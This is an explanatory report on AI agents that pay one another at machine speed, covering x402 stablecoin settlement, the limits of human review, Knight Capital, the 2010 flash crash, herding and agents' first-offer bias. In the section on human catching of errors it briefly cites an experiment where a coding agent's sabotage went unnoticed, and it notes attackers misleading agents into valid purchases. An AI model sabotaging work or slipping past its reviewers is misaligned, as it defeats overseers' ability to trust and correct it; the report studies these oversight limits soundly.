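# AI Agents That Trade and Pay at Machine Speed: Built-In Controls and the Governance of Settlement

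## How software agents pay, and what settlement means

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little human input. Since 2025, developers have begun to give these agents money. An agent can now buy a dataset, rent computing power or pay a more capable model for help, and the seller may be another agent. Payment firms have used AI for much longer. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), traces this use back to the rule-based system that American Express used to authorize credit in the 1980s. In the following decades, software scored payments for fraud and credit risk, but a person still started each payment.

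Settlement is the transfer of money that discharges a payment obligation. A shopper who pays by card can leave once the bank approves the purchase, but the banks move the money days later. That delay gives everyone time to catch a mistake. When agents pay one another, the delay can shrink to about two seconds.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a research firm wants a report on port congestion, and its agent finds a useful dataset for five cents. The seller is also an agent, run by a data company. The two use x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025 for paying inside an ordinary web request. The timings below come from a developers' guide by Avalanche, a blockchain that competes with Coinbase's blockchain, Base. They are rough, since the guide's step times for Base add up to slightly more than the total it gives.

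The principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts, sets the goal. Someone at the research firm writes the task, sets a budget and puts stablecoins into the agent's wallet. (A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, here one dollar.) The setup takes minutes, and nobody at the firm has to do anything afterwards. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis showing that by the third quarter of 2026 the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025.

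The agent then searches a catalogue, picks the dataset and asks the seller's server for the file. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, currency, network and address to pay. The request and the reply each take about a tenth of a second. The guide leaves out the time the agent's language model needs to choose, which is often several seconds.

In the model in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the agent then hands the chosen offer to a separate wallet program, which runs the payment. The wallet signs a payment instruction containing the payer, the payee, the amount, a period of validity and a one-time number that stops anyone from using the instruction twice. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a tenth of a cent, valid for 106 seconds. Signing takes about half a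 second.

Authorization means checking that an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it and is within set limits. The seller's server forwards the signed message to a facilitator, a company that handles payments for many sellers. The facilitator checks the signature and the payer's balance and compares the amount and payee with the seller's terms. The guide gives no separate time for this step. Nobody checks whether the firm needs the dataset. Valentin points out in *The Agent Economy* that a purchase nobody wanted can still have a valid signature, because an attacker can mislead the agent before it signs. The seller relies on the facilitator's check and prepares the file.

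The next step in most payment systems is clearing, in which banks exchange payment details and work out who owes whom, often offsetting many payments against each other. The five-cent purchase skips this step because an x402 payment normally settles individually. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a variant with a step similar to clearing. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers in one transaction.

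To settle the payment, the facilitator submits the signed message to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and five cents move from the firm's balance to the seller's. According to the guide, this takes about two seconds on Base, one on Avalanche and 12 to 15 minutes on Ethereum. Wang and colleagues call the settled payment effectively irreversible. If the file turns out to be junk, the firm can get its money back only if the seller sends it as a new payment.

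The server delivers the file in about a tenth of a second, and the blockchain keeps a public record of the two addresses and the amount. An auditor would also want to know what the buyer received and who controls each wallet, but the record does not show either, and a signed receipt is optional.

The whole exchange takes 2 to 2.5 seconds on Base. Asking a person to approve it would make little economic sense. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, a manual confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents if the person's time is worth $25 an hour. That covers 4 to 14 seconds of attention and may cost more than the dataset. Software can also start one purchase before another finishes. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that bought something every third of a second for 52 days, with no pause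 longer than a few minutes. Payments at this rate run at machine speed, meaning that no person can examine each one before the next takes effect.

### The parties and the ways to pay

The principal supplies the goal and the money, and the agent chooses what to buy. A payment provider checks the instruction and passes it on. In the example, the facilitator does this; in a card purchase, the buyer's and seller's banks do. A settlement operator, such as a central bank or the operators of a blockchain, runs the system in which the money changes hands.

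Davidovic and Tourpe want a firm boundary between the agent and the steps that follow it. A language model samples its output from probabilities, so the same request can lead to different answers. They argue that authorization and settlement should follow fixed rules that always treat the same instruction the same way. They offer this as a design principle and do not claim that all existing systems follow it.

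The main ways to pay differ in speed, in cost and in who stands between buyer and seller.

When a buyer pays by card, the issuing bank checks the available credit, looks for signs of fraud, and places a hold on the amount. The merchant collects the money later. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts card settlement at one to three business days and cites the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On the five-cent dataset, the fee would be about six times the price. The fee pays for, among other things, a procedure for disputing the charge.

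An instant bank transfer moves money between bank accounts within seconds, at any hour. India's Unified Payments Interface is a large example. The payer's bank checks the order, so an agent needs some form of access to its principal's account.

Real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, which central banks usually run, settle large payments individually and immediately. Their direct users are mostly banks, so an agent would normally reach such a system by working for a bank or using a bank's services.

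A stablecoin payment needs no bank account on either side, and it costs little enough for purchases of a few cents, though estimates of the cost vary. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report that the trading firm Keyrock produced with partners including Coinbase, gives $0.0001 per payment. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found about $355,583 in network fees for 136.7 million payments on Base, or about a quarter of a cent each. Bitquery estimates that fees there equal about a fifth of a typical payment. Facilitators currently pay these fees, so buyers do not see them.

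A few companies handle most of this traffic. Ling and colleagues attribute 63.54% of x402 payments on Base to a single facilitator. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6% of the value on three blockchains moved in Circle's USDC stablecoin.

### Three degrees of delegation

Writers on "agentic commerce" often run together activities that carry very different risks.

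Some agents only recommend. For example, a shopper asks for running shoes under $100, the agent compares shops, and the shopper pays. A bad recommendation does little harm because the shopper sees it before any money moves.

Other agents pay merchants on a person's behalf. The trials that Davidovic and Tourpe list include "Buy for Me," which lets Amazon's assistant complete a purchase on another company's website, and OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which lets users buy within a ChatGPT conversation. The person may confirm each purchase or sign a mandate in advance. A mandate is a machine-readable statement of how much the agent may spend and on what, and Google's AP2 protocol uses such mandates. Davidovic and Tourpe add that people typically still review and finalize the purchase.

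Agents also pay each other, like the two in the dataset example. A principal has funded each agent or set it up to sell, so the usual description, that there is no person on either side, is imprecise. But no person looks at the individual payment. Confirmation steps, holds and review queues all assume a human decision, and Hodge observes that this process has no place for them. He adds that the payments are too small for nearly every alarm that watches for large sums and too many for nearly every alarm that watches for high counts, so controls built for human customers miss them.

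### How much of this happens now

Grigera Naón reports that in the newest count, Chainalysis found a cumulative total of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, and that over 87% were for less than 10 cents. For the 30 days to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments on Base between 16,892 buying and 84,314 selling addresses. These payments totaled $639,049, or 5.5 cents on average.

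These totals are hard to reconcile. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments on Base by 23 June, so a further month of 11.6 million should have brought the total well above 138 million. Chainalysis must be using a different counting rule, or a cutoff earlier than its quarter suggests.

Nobody knows how many agents there are. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in a public registry for agents, and Harvey reports 104,000 across at least 15 directories. Registration is weak evidence of activity. One blockchain, BNB Smart Chain, held 62% of the identities in Jin and colleagues' count but only 2% of the feedback records that agents receive after dealing with others.

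A more serious difficulty is that payments cost almost nothing to fake. The facilitator pays the network fee, so anyone can raise the payment count by sending money in circles. Ling and colleagues tried to measure this by grouping wallets with the same source of funds into clusters and checking whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's cluster. Of the 136.7 million payments, 21.20% were provably fictitious. Most of those came from three wallets that paid themselves some 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds. A further 63.78% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. The researchers do not call these payments fake, because a company that holds wallets for many customers can leave the same trace through honest bookkeeping. Of the $44.1 million in total value, the genuine part could be anywhere from $187,861, the amount they can show reached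 a seller they could name, to $20.3 million, the most that was not provably manufactured.

Hodge asked how much of the real trade involves an agent, since a simple scheduled script leaves the same record. He started with $52.7 million in payments across Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about half. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that half appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. His current estimate for agents is $5,000 to $11,000 a month. This may be too low, because his tests count any payer that repeats one fixed price as a script, and many agents probably pay that way.

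Other counts depend just as heavily on which payments they include. Bitquery found $2.59 billion in August 2026 by including every payment that uses the same kind of signature, but a single contract that moves money between blockchains made up 88% of that total. After Bitquery excluded the busy wallet on Base and a one-cent loop on Polygon, about 2.2 million small payments a month remained. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, an investor in the field, gives three values for the same 30 days: $24 million as reported, $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million without circular trades.

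So the number of payments is a poor measure of demand, but better evidence of what the infrastructure can handle. Millions of payments a month go through without anyone approving them, and a faulty instruction would travel just as fast whether a language model or a ten-line script sent it.

In an official assessment in April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe called adoption early and still limited. Measured in money, that remains true in October, even on the generous estimates. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave on 30 June as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still executed the transactions. The blockchain counts cannot show whether that has changed, because they exclude purchases that an assistant makes with a shopper's card. Her description does not fit small purchases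 of data and computing by software, where a person funds the wallet and the program carries out the transactions. Chainalysis also found that around 90% of the active wallets it tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. That looks more like regular use than a one-off trial, although operators who move money in circles also top up their wallets.

The sums are still small enough that most errors would cost little. But they may grow, and the same design would carry larger payments at the same speed. What goes wrong when agents pay faster than anyone can check? Which controls work, either before the money moves or during a run of payments? And who must run them: the principal, the payment provider or the operator of the settlement system?

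## How long people take to notice and stop an error

Human review of payments means a person looks at a payment, or at information about many payments, and can stop something as a result. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", is less precise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven positions it can refer to, from setting the goal to investigating an incident afterwards, each with its own information and delay. For example, someone who approves a plan to buy shipping data will not see the agent later pay the wrong address.

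There are four main ways to review payments. To estimate how much work each takes, suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each make one payment a second, fewer than the busy wallet on Base makes. Together they make 3.6 million payments an hour.

The company could have a person approve each transaction. At 30 seconds a check, one reviewer gets through 120 payments an hour, so the company needs 30,000 reviewers working at any moment. If each works 40 hours a week, it must employ about 126,000 people. At $25 an hour, the wage in CryptoSlate's estimate, the reviewers cost $750,000 an hour. If the average payment is ten cents, they check $360,000 worth of purchases an hour.

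If a company requires approval only for payments above a threshold, smaller payments go through without a person seeing them. The reviewers' workload depends on where the company sets the threshold.

With sampling, reviewers examine a random share of payments, usually after settlement. A 1% sample is 36,000 payments an hour, which takes 300 people to review. If a single agent starts making only bad payments, one enters the sample every 100 seconds on average. With a 0.1% sample and 30 reviewers, the average interval is about 17 minutes. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often agents make mistakes, but it usually finds a bad payment only after the money has gone.

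Finally, a person can watch totals, such as spending per hour or per supplier. One person can do this for any number of payments, but will only notice errors that change the totals. If an agent sends the usual amount to the wrong seller, hourly spending doesn't change.

### What a delay costs

The time to stop is the time from the first wrong transaction to the last. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and halting the payments. The direct loss is then:

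Loss = (wrong payments per second × average value × seconds to stop) − amount recovered

If a faulty update makes every payment by all 1,000 agents wrong, and 15 minutes pass before someone halts them, the company loses 1,000 agents × $0.10 per second × 900 seconds, or $90,000. On a blockchain it can expect to recover little of this. The number of agents with the fault matters as much as the delay, since one faulty agent would lose $90 in the same time.

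A cap of $20 per agent per day would limit the loss to $20,000 a day, however slowly people reacted. Each agent would reach the cap after 200 payments, or three minutes and 20 seconds. But the cap would also stop an agent that legitimately pays ten cents every second, because it spends $8,640 a day. A cap this tight therefore suits only agents that buy in short bursts. And if nobody repairs the fault overnight, the company can lose another $20,000 the next day.

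The 15 minutes are an assumption. For a real time to stop, the best-documented case comes from share trading.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The facts are in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets. Knight Capital Americas, a broker in Jersey City, settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

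Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to the markets as one or more "child" orders. Knight wrote new code for a retail-order program that the New York Stock Exchange planned to open on 1 August 2012. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and never retested the function.

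Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system started sending a group of employees emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

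After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, and without the counter the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's software recorded that those orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 executions a second, close to the rate of the 1,000 agents in the example. Knight was left with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short sales of about $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on them, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

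Senior staff noticed a problem at the market open, when a large position began to build up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The screen that staff used to watch positions did not display the limits or give automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading volume was high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

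Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and caused more erroneous orders. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. According to an SEC press release (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first case under its rule on brokers' market access.

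People probably noticed the error early in the 45 minutes, because they were watching totals and the totals looked wrong. They seem to have spent most of the delay trying to understand the fault before cutting the connection.

Knight's router was fixed-rule software, which limits the comparison with language-model agents. The same order with the same flag caused the same error each time, and once engineers knew the cause they could remove it. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a successful test after a repair proves less. Its mistakes can also be harder to notice, because an agent misled by an attacker may make purchases of a normal size at a normal rate, whereas Knight's positions grew by billions of dollars.

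Knight's other mistakes could happen at any firm, however its software makes decisions. Warnings can go to people who do not read them, a limit can fail to block anything, and a hurried repair can make a fault worse. Mistaken payments by agents can also lose a larger share of the money involved. Knight received shares for its money, so its loss was about 7% of its $6.65 billion in positions, but a company whose agents pay the wrong address may get nothing in return.

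### How well people catch agents' mistakes

Many firms still rely on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. The study also found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and an agent that pays once a second would take ten steps in ten seconds.

Recent experiments suggest that people often miss errors when nothing looks broken. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in others it contained an error that the checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In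 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. A wrong payment with a valid signature resembles these hidden errors because it has passed every automatic check.

Participants' alertness also faded quickly after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a payment reviewer would typically see far longer runs of correct work.

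The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in the company's coding agent. To compare the two, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

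The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than an employee who handles real money. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. If people who review payments did no better than the 13.6% average, catching the first error from a single faulty agent with a 1% sample would take about 12 minutes rather than 100 seconds.

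Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a test closer to everyday payments. In a simulation, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. They approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far, but that average includes a phone call to the airport, which most people would consider harmless and which 30 of the 34 approved. For the two unrequested purchases, travel insurance for $12 and a lounge pass for $25, about a third approved.

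These participants averaged 142 seconds for their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, the company with 1,000 agents would need about 7,900 reviewers working at once instead of 30,000, and those reviewers would still let many unwanted purchases through.

Supervising several agents at once adds a further difficulty, because the supervisor must first work out which one needs attention. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly supervised several agents. Most ran two to four at a time, and they described missing the moments when an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. The researchers then built a dashboard and tested it with 16 developers. Those developers completed 63% more tasks per unit of time with the dashboard and supervised one more agent at peak, but they did not report a significant improvement in their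 sense of control or in their success at redirecting the agents.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a technology firm to run three web tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log. In a later study, also with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

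Better warnings might help, though perhaps less than hoped. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice a coding agent's sabotage. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, much clearer than Knight's 97 emails, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and web tasks, and none of it from people who approve payments for a living. Professional reviewers may do better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, although experience with AI agents made no difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Moving from approving each action to watching the agent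 looks sensible, but it only works if the agent is slow enough to interrupt.

A firm can test how good its own reviewers are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and submitting deliberately faulty proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the firm's policy states. Where people step in only when something goes wrong, the recommended measures include the time until someone responds, the time until that person is competently in control, and what the agent does in the meantime. These come close to a direct measure of how long people take to stop an error. The paper gives no results from payment firms.

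### Is approval above a threshold enough?

A company could reasonably reply that nobody proposes to check every ten-cent payment. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft argued in a response to a US government consultation that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Some evidence suggests that people take more important questions more seriously. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the gap may exist because users want changes to a plan, though that would still mean they had read it.

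A threshold makes sense for occasional large payments, but it does little about small payments that add up. With a threshold of $20, the 1,000 agents could lose $360,000 an hour in ten-cent payments without triggering a request for approval.

An agent can also split a large payment into small ones. At one payment a second, it can send $5,000 as 500 payments of $10 in a little over eight minutes. An attacker might do this deliberately, but it can also happen innocently when a seller charges per request. Knight's router, SMARS, routinely split parent orders into child orders. The firm checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, but a person who examined the 212 parent orders would have found nothing wrong, because the error arose afterwards, in the child orders. A threshold on each agent's running total would deal with both problems, but software would have to keep the count and hold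 the next payment.

Reviewers also tire. Even if only one payment in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, that produces 3,600 requests an hour, enough to occupy 30 reviewers at 30 seconds each. Each reviewer would reach 50 decisions in 25 minutes, and after 50 decisions Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. Asking less often does not guarantee closer attention. Yan had another group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, and most chose "ask me". They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which requests they saw.

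Referring uncertain cases to a person can also take a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. If payments needed review as often as the tasks in that test, even the lower rate would mean over a million reviews an hour for the 1,000 agents.

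Davidovic and Tourpe recommend more human approval for high-risk and high-value payments, but they warn, citing the Bank of England, that the delay can increase liquidity risk, the risk of not having money on hand when a payment falls due. Banks often rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If a reviewer holds a large payment for an hour, the receiving bank may have to borrow or delay its own payments. The delay can also weaken a hedge, a transaction meant to offset a risk, because prices may move before it takes effect.

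These delays would be longest during an emergency. Thirty reviewers can just keep up with 3,600 requests an hour. If the number doubles for one hour, they end it with 3,600 requests still waiting, and the last payment waits another hour. Many of the held payments may be valid. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore call human review insufficient on its own, particularly when failures come quickly or in clusters, and want automated safeguards that do not depend on someone stepping in at the right moment.

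## What happens when agents react to one another

Knight lost money because its own software was faulty. Agents can also cause losses even when each one does what its principal asked, because one agent's output becomes another's input. A seller's agent reads a rival's price and changes its own, the rival's agent responds to the new price, and so on. A person who checked either agent alone might find nothing to correct.

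### Two sensible rules and a $23 million book

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 developmental biology book, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for a week and explained what had happened in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

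Either rule makes business sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen's guess about bordeebook is that it did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. But together, the two rules multiplied the price in each round by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

After n rounds, a price that started at P has grown to P × 1.268ⁿ. Rising from $100 to $1 million, a 10,000-fold increase, takes ln(10,000) ÷ ln(1.268), or about 39 rounds. That would take 39 days at one round a day, 39 seconds at one round a second, and 13 seconds for two agents as quick as the busy wallet on Base.

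A much smaller markup would also have sent the price up, because it only had to exceed the 0.17% by which Profnath undercut its rival. With a markup of 1%, the price needs about 1,117 rounds to grow 10,000-fold. That takes about three years at one round a day, which is plenty of time for somebody to notice, but less than 19 minutes at one round a second.

Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. By then both sellers had been asking more than a million dollars for at least ten days, since the prices took ten rounds of increases to reach the peak from where his laboratory first saw them.

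Eisen mentions no buyer. A person who saw such a price would look elsewhere, and a buying agent with a spending limit would refuse it, but an agent told to buy the book without a limit might pay. Eisen noted that neither seller's software had a "sanity check" on its prices. A ceiling of $500 would have ended the climb within days, but a rule against raising the price by more than 30% at a time would not have stopped it, because each rise was about 27%.

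### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a process similar to the booksellers' loop, which involved two programs and one book, ran through the US stock market. Share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The figures here come from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

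Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual orders and programs that took price and time into account.

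The rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They bought about 3,300 contracts more than they sold, and at 2:41 they began selling them. Over the next few minutes, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. This raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

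By 2:45:13 the fast firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the report calls a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under a rule to sell 9% of trading volume, that activity would lead to about 2,400 more sales, or 12 times the firms' net purchases. Orders to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

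At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate banking committee for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said that the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. During the pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was recovering. Because the program followed the same rule as the price fell and as it rose, that rule cannot explain the crash without the reactions of other traders.

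The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis was starting. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Many of these programs stopped at about the same time. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could not keep up with volumes that had risen nearly tenfold in many shares, and others left the market. Each firm's pause protected that firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms post to meet their duty to quote. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

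More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel them all. Share trades took three days to settle at the time, so the money had not yet moved. Trades below the 60% cutoff stood, so an investor who sold at 59% below the earlier price was stuck with the loss. Traders told the investigators that the process was opaque, and the report warns that people may stop trading when they don't know which trades will stand.

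People in the market disagreed about the cause. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quoted several who doubted that the mutual fund's sale was to blame. The press named the seller as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors, used the exchange's detailed trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded the same way on 6 May as on the three days before. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They said his orders had contributed to the imbalance in the E-Mini market on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

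The dispute is mainly about what set off the fall, and programs may have amplified it whoever started it. If Kirilenko and his co-authors are right, the danger is harder to spot in advance, because a supervisor would have seen the fast firms behaving much as they did on an ordinary day. The Sarao case shows that someone can also deliberately feed such programs false signals.

### Herding

The firms that left the stock market on 6 May used different programs, but they were all watching the same falling prices. Herding means that many agents do the same thing at the same time because they share models, data or goals, and agents built on the same language model may share all three.

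Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of misreading a listing and paying for something useless. If their errors are independent, about ten of them make the mistake, and almost never more than 25. If all of them misread exactly the same listings, then usually none makes the mistake, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases. In between, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

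√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

where n is the number of agents, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors. With no correlation the result is about 3, and with a correlation of 0.1 it is about 32. So a weak link between individual agents makes the total ten times more variable. A company that tests its agents one at a time would measure the 1% and miss the correlation.

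In a pricing experiment reported in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), copies of some models always chose the same opening price. The agents, acting for sellers, set these prices without knowing anything about their rivals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose 2.50 in all 220, although the settings allowed random variation. The opening prices of GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model varied widely, so agents that share a model do not always behave identically.

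Central banks have begun to study herding, the tendency of investors to make the same decisions. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated financial market where language-model agents will manage portfolios. The researchers will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules to find out which conditions strengthen or weaken herding. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The project covers investment decisions rather than payments, but agents that react together may also pay together, which can leave banks short of cash.

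### The first offer usually wins

Agents can also harm a market through what they reward. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents traded for both buyers and businesses. A buyer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

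Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as live music. The researchers scored a purchase as follows:

Benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase included everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items, so a correct meal at the average price of $12 gave the customer a benefit of $12. A meal at the same price without the live music lost the customer the whole $12.

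When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. The agents accepted first offers 60% to 100% of the time and third offers hardly ever. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. The stronger models paid little attention to the order of the search results, so they were favouring the first offer to arrive rather than the first business listed.

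This test recorded which offers the agents chose, but not how much customers lost as a result. Another experiment in the study suggests the loss can be large. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse.

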